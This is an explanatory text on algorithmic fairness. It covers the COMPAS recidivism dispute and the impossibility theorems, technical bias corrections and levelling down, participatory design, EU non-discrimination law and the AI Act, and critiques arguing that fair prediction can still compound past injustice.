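The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. The gap comes only from the difference in base rates. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep the PPV at 80%, the office would have to let group A's false negative rate rise to 80%. It would then catch 100 of the 500 underpayers in group A instead of 400.

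### COMPAS and the impossibility results

A dispute about criminal courts made this arithmetic famous. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, using a questionnaire with no question about race. Courts use the scores in decisions about sentencing, parole and release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica alleged that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

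For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and checked whether the police arrested each person for a new offence within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a flag. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 White defendants (23%). It made the opposite error more often for White defendants, rating 48% of those who were arrested again as low risk, compared with 28% of the Black defendants who were arrested again.

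Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally predictive for both races. ProPublica's data largely support this. Among the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were arrested again. Northpointe called the racial gap in errors a natural consequence of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different scores. ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought such a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

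COMPAS does worse by Northpointe's standard when the groups compared are men and women. Within two years, 61% of the men rated high risk reoffended but only 48% of the women, so the same rating exaggerated women's risk compared with men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. This is another case in which ignoring a protected characteristic makes a system less fair by a widely accepted measure.

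Chouldechova used the formula above to show that Northpointe's and ProPublica's figures could both be correct. In her version of the data, police rearrested 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants. If two groups have different base rates, a tool with the same PPV for both cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it can miss the same share of true cases in each.

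The difference in base rates explains most of the gap that ProPublica found. On its own, it would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the cut-off also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were later rearrested than of the White defendants who were.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

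- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out to be positive cases, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: the people who turn out to be positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: the same is true of the people who turn out to be negative cases.

A scoring system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let *y* be the average score of a group's positive cases and *x* that of its negative cases. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group equals its base rate *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*. This rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, *x* would have to equal both 1 − *y* and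 a quarter of 1 − *y*. This is possible only if *x* and 1 − *y* are both zero, which means that every positive case scores 1 and every negative case scores 0.

The theorem applies to any method of producing scores, so a judge who estimates risks without a computer faces the same limit. When base rates are equal, a system can meet all three conditions without being useful, for example by giving everyone the same score.

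Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants in Broward County the same false positive rate as White defendants, with a PPV of 59% for both groups, would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. But if the PPVs are allowed to differ even slightly, many more combinations of error rates become possible. She thought accepting unequal PPVs would be best in at least some cases, and that courts could do this by using a different cut-off for each group.

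The gap matters because the flag can affect sentences. Suppose a judge sends flagged defendants to prison for 12 months and the others home. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would then spend 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months, longer in prison on average than White ones. Criminal records do not fully explain the gap. The odds that COMPAS would wrongly flag a Black defendant were 2.6 times those for a White defendant, and still 1.7 times after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

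All these figures count arrests, not offences. American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If they catch offenders of one race more often than those of another, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and neither Northpointe's figures nor ProPublica's measure what they appear to measure.

### Whether fairness requires equal rates

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden concludes that most of the measures in the impossibility results are not requirements of fairness, whereas a common reading of those results is that no prediction can be fair. He tests eleven of the measures on a case in which nothing unfair happens.

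Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the rates on their labels, ten people in each room get heads.

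| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria, although the rooms have equal base rates. But it treats nobody worse because of their room, and no better algorithm exists. It makes more mistakes about people in room B because coins with a chance of heads close to 0.5 are harder to predict. The example therefore leaves only calibration within groups as a possible requirement of fairness. Hedden also finds calibration attractive on its own merits, because if a score of 7 meant a higher risk for men than for women, a judge would have a reason to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently.

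One reply, from Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) in *People are not coins*, is that the label on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas most predictions about a person rely on data about similar people. Fairness may require a measure in the second situation that it does not require in the first.

Hedden tries to answer this kind of reply in advance. If borrowers are sent at random to two rooms, any calibrated algorithm that predicts real behaviour, such as repaying a loan, may have different error rates in the two rooms, but it does nobody an injustice because of their room. This is correct, but it depends on the rooms being arbitrary. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and affects which features people have. The example therefore proves that unequal error rates can be innocent, but not that they are innocent when the groups are Black and White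 defendants, and Hedden allows that they may be evidence of unfairness.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further than Hedden and rejects even calibration as a requirement. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, he argues that people do not consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and he sees no good reason to hold algorithms to a different standard.

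A third response is to weaken calibration instead of abandoning it. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases. The conflict between the measures therefore partly results from how strictly people define them.

On a harm-based account, the importance of an error depends on whether it hurts people, how badly, and how well off they were to begin with. No ratio is valuable for its own sake, so a philosopher who traces the wrong of discrimination to its results can consistently reject a leading measure of results. If a flag leads to prison, the false positive rate deserves the most attention. If it leads to extra nursing, as it did in the hospital, the false negative rate matters more, because the sick patients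 whom the software misses are the ones who suffer. An unequal rate is a reason to look for harm, but sometimes the best remedy lies outside the software. Hedden compares this to a charge for driving in the city at rush hour, which falls hardest on poor commuters. The city could keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes.

### Correcting the data

Where the remedy does lie in the software, engineers can change the training data, the training itself or the finished model's decisions.

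*Reweighing*, which Amsterdam used on a model for checking welfare applications, leaves every past case as it is but makes some count for more than others in training. The weight of each case is:

w = P(g)P(y)/P(g, y)

Here *g* is the person's group and *y* the recorded outcome. The top of the fraction is the share of the data that would have this combination if group and outcome were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually has it. Suppose an employer's records cover 1,000 applicants, and it hired 300 of the 500 men and 100 of the 500 women:

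| | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 200 |
| Women hired | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 200 |
| Men rejected | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Women rejected | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 300 |

After weighting, 40% of each sex count as hired, so a model can no longer learn from these records that men are more likely to be hired. This brings the model's selection rates for men and women closer together but does not guarantee that they will be equal, because the model still uses other features that differ between the sexes.

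Reweighing makes sense if the old decisions were prejudiced, but it introduces errors if the records are accurate. At the tax office, it would train the software as if 35% of each group had underpaid, when the true figures are 50% for group A and 20% for group B. The software would then tend to underestimate the risk in group A and overestimate it in group B. Reweighing also leaves the labels unchanged, so a good applicant whom the employer rejected for being a woman still appears in the data as an example of someone not to hire, though with a little less influence.

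### Correcting the training

Ordinary training looks for the rule that makes the fewest or least costly mistakes. An engineer can add a constraint, for example that the false positive rates of two groups may differ by no more than two percentage points. A softer version adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The number λ sets how much extra error the engineer will accept to shrink the gap. At zero, the gap has no effect on the model. A very high value may make the model give everyone the same answer, which closes the gap but is useless.

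*Adversarial training* uses two models, a predictor and an adversary. The adversary is trained to predict each person's group from the predictor's output. Engineers train the predictor to be accurate and to make the adversary fail. If the adversary receives only the predictions, this pushes the system towards equal selection rates. If it also receives the true outcomes, this pushes the system towards equal error rates, since the predictions must then contain no information about group among people with the same outcome.

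These methods can equalise whichever measure the engineer selects, but the impossibility results imply that doing so will usually make some other measure less equal. The methods may also fail without anyone noticing. A weak adversary may fail to guess people's group from predictions that still reveal it, and a gap that is small in the training data can widen again when the system is used on new people. How much these methods reduce accuracy is also disputed.

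### Correcting the decisions

The most influential method of the third kind comes from Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It leaves the model unchanged and changes how an organisation turns the model's scores into decisions. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) identifies two strategies in this method, separate thresholds for each group and partly random thresholds, and examines the ethics of each.

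Imagine a university that scores applicants on their chance of finishing a degree and admits those who score above 70. Of the applicants who would finish, 80% of those from rich homes score above 70, but only 60% of those from poor homes do. Lowering the cut-off to 62 for poor applicants would admit 80% of the poor applicants who would finish. This would equalise the two groups' false negative rates, a standard that Hardt, Price and Srebro call equal opportunity.

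The lower cut-off also admits more poor students who will drop out. And a poor applicant with a score of 65 now gets in when a rich applicant with 65 does not, even though both have the same chance of finishing if the scores are calibrated. People who think a decision must not depend on status consider this discrimination, while those who judge by results may accept it to avoid wasting the talent of poor applicants. The university must also know each applicant's background when it decides, and the law may not allow it to use that information.

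Equalised odds is harder to achieve, because one cut-off per group can rarely match both error rates. Making some decisions at random can close the gap. Suppose the tax office wants group B's false positive rate to be 20%, like group A's, while still missing 20% of underpayers in each group. It can split group B at random, following the software's predictions for 80%, auditing 16% whatever the software predicts, and leaving 4% alone. The office will still catch 160 underpayers in group B, but it will audit 160 honest members of the group instead of 40.

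### Levelling down

The tax office has now achieved equalised odds by auditing 120 more honest people in group B, which helps no one in group A. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many methods for making models fair work this way, making the better-off group worse off or even harming every group. If a method measures only the gap between groups, it can close that gap by harming the better-off group instead of helping the worse-off one.

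The problem is most serious in medicine. If a scan reader finds 90% of cancers in light-skinned patients and 80% in dark-skinned ones, a hospital could equalise the rates by ignoring some of the cancers it finds in light-skinned patients. An engineer who adds a penalty for the gap may do something close to this without realising. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell favour *levelling up*, in which designers set a minimum level of performance and improve the system for any group that falls below it.

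The harm-based account is the best reason for looking at group results and also the best reason to reject levelling down. It focuses on how badly off people are, and the extra audits help nobody. A strict egalitarian could reply that equality has some value in itself, but that is a weak defence to offer the 120 people.

Some losses to the better-off group are not levelling down, because someone else gains. When a hospital programme has a fixed number of places, giving one to a sicker Black patient means taking it from a healthier White patient. On a view that gives priority to the worse off, the first patient's gain is greater than the second's loss. The levelling-down objection applies when the benefit is not scarce, as with a correct diagnosis, or when the correction consists of adding mistakes. In those cases it is usually better to collect more informative data on the group that the system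 serves badly. This is probably less popular than changing a threshold because it takes longer and costs more.

### Several groups at once

Most of these measures compare two groups, but everyone belongs to several. Suppose that 100 White men, 100 White women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply for jobs. The employer hires 60 of the White women and 60 of the Black men, but only 20 of the White men and 20 of the Black women. Its hiring rate is 40% for each sex and 40% for each race. An auditor who checks sex and race separately will find equal rates, even though the employer hired Black women at a third of the rate of Black men.

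Grazioso and colleagues report that Michael Kearns and others named this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to fix the result. Kearns and his co-authors require equal rates across every subgroup defined by a combination of protected characteristics, and weight each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's size.

Group size matters because combining characteristics quickly produces many small subgroups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two categories for disability make 80 combinations. If 960 people apply, each combination contains 12 of them on average. Even if every applicant has the same 40% chance of being hired, about 8% of groups of 12 will have two hires or fewer, which is less than half the expected rate. Among 80 groups, about six or seven would therefore appear to show bias by chance alone.

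Ferrara shows that audits with a fixed limit on the permitted gap often flag small groups because of noise, and that they overlook real disparities in large groups when those disparities stay within the limit. Ferrara instead uses a statistical test suited to the size of the group, and calculates the smallest disparity that the data could reveal. If a disparity is smaller than that, an audit can neither establish bias nor rule it out. Reporting this uncertainty is honest, but it will frustrate members of small groups, who often have the most reason to suspect discrimination.

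Auditors often assess decisions with more than two outcomes by testing one outcome against all the others combined, but Grazioso and colleagues show that this can distort the results. Suppose a hospital's software sorts patients into urgent, routine and no treatment, and misses one urgent case in five among both men and women. If it classes the men it misses as routine and the women it misses as needing no treatment, a test of "urgent" against everything else will show the same error rate for both. Grazioso and colleagues have developed measures that keep the outcomes separate and published software to calculate them. They also found that equal selection rates and equal error rates, which conflict in yes-or-no decisions when base rates differ, can coexist when there are more outcomes, but only under very specific conditions.

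## The view that the people affected must help decide what counts as discrimination

Someone must choose between equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration, usually the engineers who build a system or the organisation that buys it. The people it scores rarely have a say. Giovanola and Tiribelli call this exclusion *agency bias* and list it among the biases of medical software. Patients who have no part in developing or evaluating a model may lack the resources, education or political influence to notice its errors and get them corrected.

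Aizenberg and van den Hoven want the people affected by an AI system to be involved from the start. Their approach, *Design for Values*, takes non-discrimination as given but has designers work out what it means in each setting with the people affected. They expect this to produce better requirements and more trust in the result.

### Fairness as a property of code

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that calling software fair is a category error, because fairness belongs to whole institutions, such as a court or a firm's hiring process, and software is only one part of them. For example, a risk tool might recommend releasing 70 of every 100 Black defendants and 70 of every 100 White defendants before trial. If judges overrule 20 of those recommendations for Black defendants and 5 for White defendants, 50 Black and 65 White defendants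 are released, so the court's release rates are unequal even though the tool's recommendation rates are equal.

A definition of fairness may also suit one institution but not another. False positives are serious in a criminal court, but when software wrongly passes a CV, the only loss to the employer is the time spent on an interview.

Selbst and colleagues add that discrimination is procedural, contextual and contestable, and that a mathematical formula leaves out all three qualities. It is procedural because the law often asks why someone acted. An employer who sacks a worker because of her race breaks the law, while one who sacks her for another reason may not, even though the outcome is the same. It is contextual because what counts as discrimination depends on the trait, the area of life and who is deciding. It is contestable because people argue about it in parliaments, courts and campaigns,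 and sometimes change their minds. An engineer who fixes one definition in code takes a side in that argument, often without telling anyone. Selbst and colleagues object to treating a system as fair because it satisfies a mathematical definition, though they do not reject such definitions altogether.

This argument shows that somebody must choose a definition, but that could be a legislature or a court rather than the people affected. The case for consulting them depends on whether they know things that engineers, judges and legislators would otherwise miss.

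### Three kinds of investigation

Design for Values combines three kinds of work borrowed from an older method, Value Sensitive Design. *Conceptual* investigation involves identifying the people with a stake in the system, including those who never use it but live with its effects. It also involves identifying the values at issue and making a first attempt to define them.

In an *empirical* investigation, designers find out what these people need, fear and have experienced. They can interview or survey them, watch them at work or build prototypes with them. Designers can also write *value scenarios*, short imagined stories about the system in use, which help people think about misuse and about effects that take years to appear.

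In the *technical* investigation, the team builds and tests possible solutions. The order is not fixed, and a prototype often reveals a conflict that makes the team revisit the interviews or the definition of the value.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven advise designers to put off the obvious technical solution so that people they might otherwise overlook can suggest alternatives. Designers should also notice when a participant goes quiet, because the process may be shutting that person out.

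Another part of the method is to ask what an activity achieves besides its immediate goal. A university could use software to recommend courses that fit a student's grades and specialisation. But a human adviser also builds trust, draws out interests the student had not considered and offers support when the student is anxious. The university might therefore let software draft the plan but still have an adviser talk with the student.

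The resulting requirements can be technical, such as a limit on an error rate, or social, such as training for staff. If no design meets them, the organisation should not use AI for the task.

### An invented example: career breaks

Suppose a delivery company wants software to shortlist applicants for planning jobs. It trains a model on past employees' records, and the model rejects almost everyone who has spent more than a year out of paid work. Of every 100 qualified women who apply, 30 have had such a break, compared with 10 of every 100 qualified men. The model therefore passes about 70% of qualified women and 90% of qualified men.

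The design team starts with the value of equality and treats non-discrimination as part of it. It first proposes the norm that qualified men and women should have the same chance of being shortlisted. An engineer could meet this norm by lowering the cut-off for women.

The team then interviews recruiters, managers and 30 past applicants, including people the company turned down. Several women had stayed at home with small children. One man had nursed his dying father, and another, a refugee, had waited two years for a work permit. A lower cut-off for women would not help either of these men. The team also writes a value scenario in which every employer in the region buys the same software. An applicant with a one-year break gets no interviews, so her break gets longer and her chances get worse every month.

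The managers also worry that planners who have been away may not know the current routing software. The team looks into this and finds that new planners learn the software in two weeks. The participants agree on a different norm: a career break must not reduce a qualified applicant's chance of reaching the shortlist, unless the company can show that the break makes the person worse at this job.

The team translates the norm into requirements that it can test:

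| | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The model receives total years of experience, not the dates of each job | A second model, given the same data, guesses who has had a break little better than chance |
| Scoring | Qualified applicants reach the shortlist at similar rates with or without a break | Among applicants who pass a separate skills test, the two rates differ by less than five percentage points |
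| Appeal | A rejected applicant can ask for a fresh decision from a recruiter who has not seen the score | The company answers within ten working days and records how many appeals succeed |

The first prototype fails the data test because the year of an applicant's last safety certificate reveals the break, so the team removes the year. Applicants who try out the appeal form then object to a box asking them to explain their break, since one of them was treated for cancer and does not want an employer to know. Here non-discrimination conflicts with privacy, so the team replaces the box with a short work test. If the scoring test still fails after further attempts, the company does not use the software.

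An engineer working alone could have thought of all this, but the usual comparison of men and women would have suggested a different remedy. The interviews gave the team a reason to look further.

### Control over how others see you

In a later paper, *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments*, Aizenberg, Dennis and van den Hoven (2023) study software that uses recorded interviews or games to score job seekers on traits such as teamwork. They identify the assumptions behind such scores by drawing on several decades of writing about psychological testing, not by running an experiment.

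They identify four assumptions: a trait is stable over time and between settings; each person has one true level of it; any variation between measurements is error; and a number can represent the trait meaningfully. These assumptions are reasonable for the ability to lift a given weight but fit teamwork or creativity badly. What counts as good teamwork depends on the job and the colleagues, and the same person may show it differently in different places.

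Aizenberg and colleagues give the example of Paul, a job seeker who describes how his team covered for sick colleagues during the pandemic. In a face-to-face interview, the employer can ask what he means, and he can correct her if she misunderstands. In an automated interview, software turns his words, voice and facial expressions into a score. If the score is low, the employer may never hear the story. Paul has lost what they call *autonomy over self-representation*, a say in how others see him, which they regard as part of human dignity.

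Aizenberg and colleagues also say that the software cannot grasp the meaning of Paul's story. This is no longer true of software in general, because language models can now follow such an account. But Paul still can't see or correct how the software has interpreted him. Aizenberg and colleagues concede that human interviewers misjudge people too, and that hearing applicants properly takes time and money, especially when there are many. They still consider it unacceptable to impose a fixed score for traits whose meaning depends on the setting.

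This complaint is different from one about discrimination, because software that misrepresented everyone to the same degree would show no difference between groups but would still fail Paul.

Experimental evidence suggests that automated assessment changes how people present themselves. Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse (2026) report in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, based on research with more than 13,000 participants, that candidates who believe an algorithm is judging them emphasise their analytical strengths and play down empathy and creativity. An employer that uses such a tool to look for empathy may therefore see less of it. Selbst and colleagues had warned that a new tool can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

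### Why European equality law resists automation

European case law separately supports the claim that discrimination depends on context. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed decisions of the European Court of Justice and some national courts. A claimant must show that there is a harm, that it falls significantly on a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the effect on others in a similar situation. The accused organisation must then justify its rule or otherwise refute the claim.

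Judges make choices at each step. If a company advertises a job online, they might compare everyone the advertisement could reach, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants. Courts also disagree about how concrete the comparison must be. The European Court refused to treat country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin when a Danish lender demanded extra identification. A Swedish court accepted that a language requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, though it found the requirement justified.

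There is also no fixed threshold for how large a disparity must be. The European Court has found a presumption of discrimination where women made up 80%, 87% or 89% of the people a rule disadvantaged. An adviser to the court thought that 60% would probably be "quite insufficient". At the invented delivery company, women make up 75% of the qualified applicants whom the software rejects for a career break (30 of every 40), and no programmer could look up whether that is enough. A smaller disparity may be enough if it has persisted for years, and the separate European Court of Human Rights has accepted less where the people affected belonged to a minority such as the Roma.

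Wachter and colleagues call this approach *contextual equality* and consider its flexibility deliberate and valuable. But it leaves developers free to choose whichever measure makes their system look fairest. It also relies on victims to notice discrimination, which they rarely can when software makes the decision. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose that organisations routinely report one measure, *conditional demographic disparity*, as evidence for a court to interpret. This measure compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant way.

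If equal numbers of qualified men and women apply to the delivery company, women are 75% of those rejected but 44% of those accepted. The disparity disappears when the company compares only people with the same history of career breaks, because the software rejects men with breaks too. Whether this clears the company depends on whether a career break is a legitimate reason to reject someone. That was already the question in dispute, and a judge can use the measure to identify it but not to settle it.

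*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), a later comparison of technical measures with European case law, adds that both lawyers and computer scientists often leave their moral assumptions unstated. Neither work shows that affected people should decide what counts as discrimination. Wachter and colleagues leave that decision to judges, who hear from claimants only after a complaint.

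### Impact assessments under the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, on *fundamental rights impact assessments*, is the closest that European law comes to requiring such an inquiry in advance. According to *Article 27* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, certain organisations must complete an assessment before they start using a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often; which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them; who will oversee it; and what will happen if the harm occurs.

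According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or price their life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers. The delivery company would have to tell applicants that it uses high-risk AI, but would not have to assess the effect on their rights.

An Article 27 assessment also differs from Design for Values in who takes part and when. The article does not require organisations to consult the people affected, although the Act's preamble suggests that they could. The assessment is due before an organisation first uses a system, but by then a supplier may already have chosen what to predict and which data to use. Aizenberg and van den Hoven regard impact assessments as useful for identifying what a system must not do. They see their own method as a way to find out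 what people want from it as well.

Nobody has to carry out an Article 27 assessment yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment published in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. In *AI Omnibus*, the civil-society organisation ECNL opposed the delay and warned that suppliers would rush non-compliant systems onto the market before the new date of December 2027.

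Companies can also prepare for the Act without consulting anyone. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the Act's requirements into eleven groups and breaks each into specific checks, for example that a human operator can take control at any time. The checks come from the law, technical standards, audit manuals and research. Such checks make it easier to compare companies than separate rounds of interviews would, but they can only find the problems their writers thought of.

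### Who takes part, and who decides when they disagree

Aizenberg and van den Hoven themselves ask who chooses the participants, how to tell whether the participants agree, how many rounds are enough and whether an outside body should certify the process. They hope case studies will answer some of these questions.

The choice of participants may matter most. Selbst and colleagues fear that researchers will become "accidental kingmakers" by listening to groups that already have contacts or a public voice. At the delivery company, the easiest people to interview are its own employees, whom the software did not reject. People with career breaks who have given up applying are much harder to find. Advocacy groups can help, but if the company picks the participants, it can pick people who are likely to agree with it.

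Even well-chosen participants may disagree, because their interests conflict. The company has a fixed number of jobs, so hiring more applicants with career breaks means hiring fewer others. Aizenberg and van den Hoven want the state and democratic institutions to oversee the process and settle disputes that participants cannot. This is sensible, but it means that courts and legislatures will again decide the hardest cases.

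A majority might also vote away a minority's protection. Suppose 18 of the company's 20 participants have never had a career break and think a long absence shows a lack of commitment. They cannot remove non-discrimination from the list of values, because Design for Values takes its values from human rights and does not put them to a vote. But they can interpret non-discrimination so narrowly that the software continues to reject people who have had career breaks. The best safeguard is to treat the law as a minimum that consultation can add to but not reduce. This safeguard protects women and ethnic minorities better than it protects poor people, since many discrimination laws do not cover class or income.

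There is little evidence on whether consultation changes what organisations build. The 2020 paper sets out a method but does not report a system built with it. Two students whom Aizenberg advised at Delft University of Technology have since designed tools for job seekers. Ter Haar Romenij (2020), in *Empowering Academic Graduates Job Search*, found that graduates and employers "do not speak the same language" and designed a platform that describes vacancies by their tasks. Ahn (2022), in *Enabling Job Seekers' Self-Representation in Job Application*, designed an online CV platform. Both worked with a client who was already developing a job platform, so neither thesis shows that consultation can lead a company to abandon scoring software.

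Consultation can at least show that different people need different things. In *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) interviewed candidates, hiring managers and recruiters about how software that matches candidates to vacancies should explain its recommendations. Candidates wanted short written explanations, hiring managers preferred charts, and recruiters wanted longer texts that they could use to persuade the other two groups. These findings can help designers write better explanations, but they don't show whether the recommendations discriminate.

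Participants may also have no power to stop a system they oppose. In Amsterdam, a panel that included welfare recipients advised against the city's model for checking welfare applications, and the city tried it out anyway.

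## The view that correcting bias leaves the underlying injustice in place

The Amsterdam panel opposed a welfare model that the city was trying to make fair. Some critics would side with the panel even if the city had succeeded. They argue that a system can pass every test that compares groups and still sort people by disadvantages that past injustice caused. Correcting the system makes the sorting more even-handed but leaves people as poor, ill or badly schooled as before. The criticism applies to race and sex, but social status is the hardest case, because a lender can't ignore income even when past injustice has lowered it.

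### A racial gap that disappears

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophy paper, describes a bank whose software grants fewer loans to an ethnic minority than to the majority. The gap disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority have suffered discrimination in schooling, housing and work, so on average they are less likely to repay.

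Some invented figures show how this works:

| | Majority: applied | Majority: approved | Minority: applied | Minority: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong finances | 700 | 560 | 400 | 320 |
| Weak finances | 300 | 60 | 600 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 620 | 1,000 | 440 |

The bank approves 80% of applicants with strong finances and 20% of those with weak finances, whatever their ethnicity. Overall, it approves 62% of majority applicants and 44% of minority applicants. A matched-pair test would find no ethnic bias. But people without loans find it harder to buy a home or start a business, so the bank's decisions help to keep the minority poor.

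The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that this counts against the bank's policy. Better measurement helps when injustice has distorted the data, as in the American hospital, but a more accurate model will not help when injustice has actually made people poorer or sicker. Hellman holds that there is a reason not to act in ways that would compound a prior injustice, though other reasons can outweigh it, for example if a loan would probably ruin the borrower. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen replies that this duty has several versions, and that decisions made with algorithms rarely breach some of them.

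Whether the lender discriminates depends on whether it is wrong to add to an injustice that other people caused. The paper that describes the bank argues that often it isn't. Suppose a family sells its house at a market price that old segregation laws still distort. The sale may help to keep the races apart, but the legislators who passed the laws are to blame. The paper concludes that nobody should use public influence to call an algorithm biased unless all reasonable people would agree that its users are shirking a responsibility. This standard is too strict, because the least demanding reasonable theory of justice would then settle every dispute. But the point about the family is sound. The bank bears more responsibility than the family because it sets the terms for thousands of borrowers, though it did not create the gap.

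### Subordination and demeaning treatment

Two philosophical accounts explain why a decision can be wrong even if it is accurate and nobody meant any harm. Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, that is, treats them as lesser beings from a position of power. Whether an act demeans people depends on what it means in that society, whatever the person intended. A supermarket that searches only the customers who pay with benefit vouchers demeans them, even if the manager is just following the theft statistics.

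In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Moreau names three ways in which discrimination fails to treat people as equals. It can unfairly subordinate them by marking them as inferior or adding to the low standing of their group. It can deny them *deliberative freedom*, the freedom to make choices without having to weigh how others will react to a trait such as their race. And it can leave them without the basic goods a person needs to take part in society as an equal. A welfare office that treats lone mothers as likely cheats may do all three, because it marks them as suspect, makes them think twice before starting a relationship, and may stop the money they live on.

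*Three ways of failing to treat others as equals*, Hellman's commentary on the book, suggests that the second and third wrongs are forms of the first. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, also doubts that lost deliberative freedom is a separate ground for complaint. The welfare office does wrong whichever view is correct, so the dispute matters little in its case.

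Moreau also distinguishes between being responsible for the cost of a harm and being to blame for it. This suggests that a government could require the lender to bear part of the cost of the gap without accusing it of wrongdoing, perhaps by having it consider other evidence of reliability, such as years of rent paid on time.

### What a perfect predictor would do

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, criticises what he calls formal algorithmic fairness, which judges a decision only by what happens at the moment someone makes it. He imagines a court with a tool that predicts reoffending perfectly. Such a tool would escape the impossibility results. But in Broward County, where the police rearrested a larger share of Black defendants than of White ones, a perfect forecast of rearrest would also flag a larger share of them, and judges who jailed everyone it flagged would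 still jail Black defendants more often. Green attributes the difference to past and present discrimination, not only to biased policing. In his view, the court would be punishing Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them.

Green proposes *substantive* algorithmic fairness as an alternative, with remedies both before and after the decision. Governments can reduce the disparities that feed into a decision, and they can make an unfavourable one less harmful afterwards. In college admissions, this would mean funding schools more equally and creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree. Each remedy eases the conflict between fairness measures. Reducing disparities brings the groups' base rates closer together, and making unfavourable decisions less harmful limits the damage when groups are flagged at unequal rates.

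However, both remedies are slow, and the people who build or buy software mostly lack the power to carry them out. Meanwhile, judges must still decide every day whether to release defendants.

### Suspicion of people who claim benefits

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much harm an accusation can do to people who depend on the state. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that officials wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud. The accusations led to debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions relied on inaccurate data that the parents had no way to correct. The prime minister and cabinet resigned over the affair in 2021.

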